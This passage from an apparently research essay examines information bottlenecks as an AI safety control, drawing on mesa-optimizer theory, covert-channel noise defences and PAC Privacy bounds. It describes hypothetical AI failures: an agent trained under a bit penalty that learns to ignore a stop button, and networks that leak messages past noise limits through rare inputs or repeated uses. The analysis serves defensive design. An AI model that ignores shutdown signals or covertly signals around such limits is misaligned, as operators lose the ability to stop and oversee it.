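Hubinger and colleagues give a different reason why compression might lead to mesa-optimizers. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a short program that searches for good actions can replace a long list of what to do in each case. They use the example of a single long maze. Directions through a maze get longer as the number of turns increases, while a program that can find a path through any maze stays the same length. Strong pressure towards short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze solver even if the training data contained only one maze.

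This argument is about the length of the program, whereas RPC limits what the program reads while it runs. The two pressures can work against each other. Suppose the route through a maze passes 100 junctions with two exits each, and a map of the maze takes 1,000 bits. A network that has memorized the route stores 100 bits and reads nothing, while a general solver doesn't store the route but has to read the map. A penalty on description length therefore favours the solver, and a penalty on reading favours memorization. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a mesa-optimizer can be simple partly because it works out the important features of its environment as it runs. A narrow interface makes it harder to work out those features at run time.

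If the maze changes every time, memorizing one route no longer works, but an encoder that sees the whole map can find the route itself and send one bit per junction across the interface. RPC doesn't limit how much its encoder computes, so a low bit rate is no evidence that the system as a whole doesn't plan.

To discourage search in a particular module, a designer would have to limit more than its inputs. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to discourage mesa-optimizers, because search takes time, and expect memory to encourage them, because it lets a network continue a calculation over several steps. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed did store its plans in such a memory. On this view, the safest receiver for a narrow interface would be a small network with no memory, but that network would also need the most bits. Hubinger and colleagues offer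 these points as hypotheses, and the experiments with RPC don't test them.

### When few bits do mean simple behaviour

There is still a good case that limited inputs make an agent easier to predict. An agent that reads nothing has to follow a fixed routine, apart from any randomness of its own. Eysenbach and colleagues proved a version of this for agents that read a little. If forecasts replace all the observations, the expected return falls by at most

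R √(C/2),

where R is the highest possible return and C is the budget in nats. The guarantee is very weak in practice. It rules out a total loss only if C is below 2 nats, which for an average episode of 100 steps means about 0.03 bits per observation. The cautious driver used 0.1 bits and the walking robot 0.3, so the theorem guarantees nothing for either of them.

A policy that reads few bits can also need very little internal computation. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) gives the example of catching a ball. A person could estimate the ball's speed and the wind, calculate where the ball will land and run there. People instead adjust their running speed to keep the ball at a fixed point in their field of view, which takes them to the right place without calculating where it will land. Pacelli and Majumdar used an information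 penalty to train simulated robots on tasks that included ball catching and grasping. These robots were often much less sensitive to sensor noise and irrelevant changes such as a new background.

The ball catcher needs a small but constant supply of information. Someone who could glance at the ball only once would have to calculate where it would land. Tightening a limit on information may therefore simplify an agent at first, by removing details it doesn't need, but tightening it further may force the agent to rely on an internal model. Nobody has measured the limit at which that change happens.

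Reading few bits also doesn't guarantee simple actions. With one bit, an agent can switch between two long routines stored in its weights, and with 30 bits per episode it can select among a billion. The limit restricts how many different responses the agent can have to its surroundings, but each response can be as elaborate as the network allows.

Penalizing an agent for surprising inputs may also teach it to ignore a stop button. Suppose an operator has a one in 1,000 chance of pressing the button at each step. Reading the button uses about 10 bits when the operator presses it, but only 0.011 bits per step on average. That is well within a budget of 0.3 bits, but if obeying the button made no difference to the agent's reward in training, the agent would save bits by ignoring it. A designer could avoid the problem by having the button cut the robot's power directly, bypassing the agent's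 interface.

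## Noise as an enforced limit in computer security and data privacy

A stop button that cuts the power works whatever the agent has learned, because the switch is outside the agent. Designers can also put noise outside the system it limits. Operating system engineers already do this to counter programs that leak secrets, and privacy researchers do it to limit what published results reveal about the underlying data.

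### Leaks through shared hardware

Some computers hold both secret and unclassified data. The operating system stops an unclassified program from reading secret files, but the programs still share hardware, and one program can detect how another uses it. This can create a covert channel, a signalling path that the designers did not intend. The program suspected of using such a channel is usually a Trojan horse, which looks useful but secretly does something else. As Gray remarks in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, human users who wanted to leak secrets could more easily pass notes in the park.

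In Gray's example, several processors share one connection, the bus, to a common memory. In each millisecond, the secret program either floods the bus with requests or makes none. The unclassified program makes requests constantly and times the replies. It records a 1 when they are slow and a 0 when they are normal, which gives 1,000 bits per second.

The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computers classed any covert channel above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. The criteria allowed channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, and advised developers to make any channel faster than 1 bit in ten seconds auditable. They allowed some leakage because slowing a covert channel often slows the system for legitimate users too. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis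 of Trusted Systems* added further recommendations for developers and evaluators in 1993.

The bus channel carried 1,000 bits per second, ten times the rate the criteria called high. Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation faced this problem in the VAX security kernel, the core of a high-security operating system. Hu (1992) describes their solution, fuzzy time, which adds noise to every clock a program can read. The kernel holds back interrupts, incoming data and anything else a program could use to measure time, and delivers them together at random moments about 20 milliseconds apart. The unclassified program then gets about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. The secret program can't detect when those readings happen, because each processor has its own random clock. The two programs could use more levels of bus traffic, but doubling the number of levels adds only one bit per reading,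 whereas the rate falls in proportion to the number of readings.

According to Gray, Hu put the remaining rate at less than 10 bits per second, and the developers reported that benchmarks slowed by only 5–6% in processor use. Those benchmarks didn't measure response time, which probably got worse because every disk request had to wait for a random tick. Fuzzy time may also be unacceptable for programs that need an accurate clock, such as those that control machinery.

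The team arrived at the figure of 10 bits per second by writing a sender and a receiver and measuring how fast they communicated, so a better-designed pair might have been faster. Gray points out that such a test gives only a lower bound on capacity, while a guarantee requires an upper bound. Hu thought the capacity was too hard to calculate, and Gray tried to calculate it without success. Trostle (1993) analyzed a model of a fuzzy time system and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, five times Hu's figure.

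The noise also has to be unpredictable, because a program that can predict the ticks can recover accurate time. By Gray's calculation, fuzzy time used more than 1,400 random bits per second, and the designers accepted a lower-quality random number generator to produce them fast enough. Modern processors make fuzzy time harder to enforce because they let programs read a counter of processor cycles. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011), in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, revisited the idea for cloud computing, where programs from different customers share a machine.

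Gray proposed an alternative whose capacity is easy to calculate. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit determines whether the processors compete for the bus as usual or take turns in fixed slots. With fixed slots, no processor can slow another down, so no message gets through. If the processors always compete and the receiver can distinguish 100 levels of traffic, the capacity is 664 bits per second. If they compete only 1.5% of the time, it is at most 10 bits per second. This works like the line that loses some of its messages, except that the designer sets the loss rate and the programs cannot change it. The scheme slows the processors down, because with four of them, each would get little more than a quarter of the bus, even while the others were idle.

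The figure of 100 levels is an assumption that Gray says would need testing. The receiver completes between 5,000 and 10,000 requests in each interval, so a perfectly precise sender could use 5,001 levels. With that many levels, competing 1.5% of the time would allow 18 bits per second. A designer who wants a limit that holds against any sender should base the calculation on 5,001 levels.

### Why a low rate can still be dangerous

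Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, object that capacity alone is a poor measure of danger. They describe a noiseless channel that sends one bit per use, but takes twice as long each time. The first use takes 1 tick of the clock, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. After n uses, the average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1)

bits per tick. This approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero, and yet the channel delivers 4 bits without error in the first 15 ticks. Another channel might send 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise from then on. Its capacity is also zero, because capacity in bits per tick describes the long run.

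A short secret can leak quickly even at a low rate. At 1 bit per second, the upper end of what the 1985 criteria accepted in most settings, a 128-bit encryption key leaks in about two minutes.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It specifies how many bits a covert message may have, how quickly it may get through and how accurately it may arrive before the leak becomes unacceptable. The designer can tighten these limits for more sensitive secrets.

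If an interface with Gaussian noise has a capacity of 0.01 bits per use, the signal has about 1.4% of the noise's power. The sender can answer a yes-or-no question by repeating a small positive value for yes or a small negative one for no, while the receiver adds up the readings. The receiver guesses the answer correctly 55% of the time after one use, 88% after 100 uses (when the capacities add up to 1 bit), and 99% after 400 uses.

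A hundred uses can take very different amounts of time. A robot that reads its sensors 50 times a second reaches a hundred in two seconds. Two language models that exchange one vector per token reach it in about a paragraph of text, and a module that sends one message a day takes more than three months.

A limit stated as a rate is therefore incomplete without the number of uses and the length of the shortest harmful message. One bit could be enough to cause harm if two modules had learned in training how to respond to it. To keep the total over 1,000 uses to 0.01 bits, a designer could allow only 0.00001 bits per use. That takes noise with 72,000 times the signal's power, which leaves almost no capacity for legitimate messages. Clearing the receiver's memory after each use would sacrifice less of that capacity and would stop the receiver from adding up readings, provided it couldn't store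 them anywhere else.

Moskowitz and Kang also show how quickly noise can make a system useless for honest users. In one type of secure database, an update to an unclassified record goes through only if every user with a copy agrees. A Trojan horse on the secret side can send a 1 by refusing and a 0 by agreeing. The system can obscure this signal by making the other users refuse at random, but honest updates then fail too. The table applies the standard capacity formula to their example with 15 users.

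| Chance that each user refuses | Capacity per attempt, in bits | Attempts needed for an honest update, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |
| 26% | 0.01 | 92 |

At 0.01 bits per attempt, an honest user needs nearly as many attempts to make one update as the Trojan horse needs to send one bit.

Noise does less harm to honest users when it affects something they hardly need. When an unclassified system sends a message to a secret one, it needs confirmation that the message arrived, and a Trojan horse in the secret system can signal by delaying that confirmation. Removing confirmations closes this channel, but messages can then get lost without anyone noticing. In Moskowitz and Kang's example, a payroll system might reset an employee's hours before the secret part had read them.

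The Pump is a device that sits between the two systems, stores each message and sends the confirmation itself, after a random delay based on the secret system's recent average response time. Kang and Moskowitz, in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, say that this limits the capacity of the timing channel without changing the average delay. They also argue that the design makes it very hard to send even a tiny message quickly, so it addresses the small message criterion.

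### From bits to a chance of success

The small message criterion asks how accurately a message may arrive, but it doesn't connect that accuracy to a number of bits. A theorem from privacy research does. Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, consider an adversary who tries to guess something about a secret. Let q be the best chance of guessing correctly before seeing any message, and p the chance afterward. If the message carries I nats about the secret (1 nat is 1.44 bits), then

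p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ I.

The left side is the KL divergence between the two chances of success. The theorem follows from the data processing inequality, because a guess is made by processing the message. It therefore holds for any question about the secret and any amount of computing power. The table gives the highest chance of success that the formula allows.

| Information in the message | If the chance was 50% before | If the chance was 1% before |
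|---|---|---|
| 1.44 bits (1 nat) | 100% | 36% |
| 0.36 bits (¼ nat) | 83.8% | 14% |
| 0.01 bits | 55.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.0014 bits (1/1,024 nat) | 52.2% | 1.5% |

The sender that repeats a small value comes close to this bound. Its receiver was right 55% of the time after one use, and no code could raise this above 55.9%.

The formula also shows that two interfaces with the same capacity can differ greatly in what a single use reveals. With 200 equally common bird species, a blind guess is right 0.5% of the time. A noisy interface with a capacity of 1 bit can raise this to 23% by delivering the correct species 23% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. An interface that can pass only two different messages also has a capacity of 1 bit, but the receiver then has at most two different guesses and can be right about only two of the 200 species, or 1% of the time. Where a single guess could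 do harm, limiting an interface to a few possible messages is therefore safer than adding noise that leaves it with the same capacity.

### Fitting noise to an algorithm's output

Xiao and Devadas developed the theorem for people who want to publish a result, such as an average or a trained model, without revealing the data behind it. Their method adds just enough Gaussian noise to keep the information below a chosen budget. The data owner typically draws a random half of the available records and runs the algorithm on them. The adversary knows all the records and the algorithm, but not which half the owner used.

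The noise is necessary because an exact result can reveal everything. For example, if every possible half of the records has a different average, the exact average reveals which half was used.

To find out how much noise to add, the owner runs the algorithm on many random halves and measures how much the output varies. If the output is a single number with variance λ and the budget is B nats, the noise variance is λ/(2B). For an output with d values, the owner first finds the directions in which the outputs vary independently of one another, at least as far as correlations go. If λᵢ is the variance in direction i, the noise variance in that direction is

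√λᵢ (√λ₁ + … + √λ_d) / (2B).

Directions in which the output hardly varies therefore get little noise. For example, if the output has a typical spread of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a budget of half a nat requires noise of about 1.05 and 0.33, respectively. The Gaussian capacity formula guarantees that the total stays within budget even if the output isn't Gaussian.

The owner has to run the algorithm enough times but doesn't need to understand it. A finite number of runs gives only an estimate of the variances, so the procedure adds a safety margin, and the guarantee holds with a confidence level the owner chooses.

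Xiao and Devadas tried this on the average of a random half of the 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10. Each picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Noise with a total length of 0.28, or about 0.005 per value, was enough to meet a budget of 1 nat. They also trained a small network on half of the 70,000 MNIST digits and added noise to its weights. With the same budget, the network's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%.

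A budget of 1 nat is loose for protecting any particular picture. As the table above shows, it allows an adversary to always know whether the owner used that picture. In the CIFAR-10 example, the owner includes each picture independently, so the information about the individual pictures adds up to at most 1 nat. The average per picture is tiny, but the budget alone doesn't prevent all the information from being about one picture.

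The noise can also be more than the budget requires. Xiao and Devadas give an example in which averaging many records already protects each individual without noise, but their method still adds some. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025), a follow-up, similarly notes that adding no noise is optimal when the budget equals what the exact output reveals.

### A million answers from one model

Later work uses much smaller budgets. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies the method to database queries, with a total budget of ¼ nat as one example. In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) add noise to a model's predictions instead of its weights, for services that answer users' queries without releasing the model. On CIFAR-10, the predictions were 87.79% accurate with a budget of 2⁻³² nats per query.

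By the formula for a single value, the noise is then about 46,000 times as large as the spread of the output. High accuracy is possible only because many predictions hardly change, whichever half of the data the owner trained on. After a million queries, the total is 0.00023 nats, and an adversary can tell whether a given picture was in the training data at most 51.08% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also used 210,000 private predictions to train a second model, which reached 91.86% accuracy and can answer any number of queries without revealing more. For this model, the bound on the adversary's success was 50.49%.

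Adding up the budgets in this way is valid only if the owner adjusts the noise as the adversary learns. An answer that would reveal little on its own may reveal a lot to someone who chose the question based on earlier answers. Zhu and colleagues have the owner track what an adversary could have concluded so far and fit the noise in each new answer to the remaining uncertainty. They proved that the leaked information then grows only in proportion to the number of queries. With an earlier method for this setting, the leakage could grow with the square of that number, so a million queries could use up a budget on the order of 200 nats. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) makes the same correction for text generation, where one secret dataset affects a long series of outputs.

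### The worst case in differential privacy

Differential privacy, the most widely used mathematical standard for private data, is a worst-case guarantee. For any two datasets that differ in one record, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other, apart from a small allowance δ. If δ is 0.00001 and a given record had a 50% chance of being in the data, an adversary guessing whether it was included will be right at most 73.1% of the time when ε is 1, and at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1. The second limit is close to what a PAC budget of 1/1,024 nat allows.

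This guarantee holds for every possible dataset, so the owner doesn't have to know how the data arose. However, it requires knowing how much a single record could change the output, which is often impractical to calculate. No useful bound is known for ordinary neural network training. Private training methods therefore limit each example's influence at every step and add noise each time, which often reduces accuracy a lot.

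PAC Privacy replaces that calculation with measurement, and its guarantee holds only for the data distribution that the owner measured. For the average of the CIFAR-10 pictures, Xiao and Devadas calculated that a worst-case method related to differential privacy would need noise with a total length of 17.7, 63 times as much as PAC Privacy needs. In return for its narrower assumptions, PAC Privacy limits guesses about the whole dataset, whereas differential privacy's protection weakens as the number of records in question grows.

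### When the sender learns to use the channel

In data privacy, the owner runs the algorithm and only the reader is hostile. With a covert channel, the sender is hostile too, which is closer to a network trained to get around a limit.

Zhu and colleagues apply PAC Privacy even when the adversary chooses the function that produces each answer, provided that the data owner can first run the function on the possible datasets and that the adversary knows nothing about the actual dataset beyond what earlier answers revealed. A designer could treat a trained network the same way by freezing its weights, measuring how its messages vary over a large collection of inputs, and adding noise fitted to that variation. For inputs of that kind, the average information in the messages would then stay within the budget, however the network encoded it.

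If the network trained further, the designer would have to remeasure the spread and refit the noise. Sending larger values would then give the network no advantage.

As with VIB, a limit on average information still lets a network send a clear message on a rare input. Suppose a network sends 1,000 on one input in a million and 0 on all others. The variance is 1, so a budget of half a nat requires noise with a typical size of only 1. If the designer's collection contains no such rare input, the measured variance is zero, and the only noise comes from the safety margin.

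For a limit that holds against every sender, the noise has to match the largest signal the interface allows, whatever the measured spread. Xiao and Devadas proved that if an output has d values and a length of at most r, Gaussian noise for a small budget B must have a total length of the order of

r √d / √B.

For an output the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 1 nat, the estimated noise required is about 2,200, nearly 8,000 times the noise that was enough for the honest average. Each value in the picture, which lies between 0 and 1, would get noise with a typical size of about 39, leaving nothing recognizable. A designer who first reduced the picture to a single value between 0 and 1, such as its average brightness, could enforce the same limit with noise of about 0.2.
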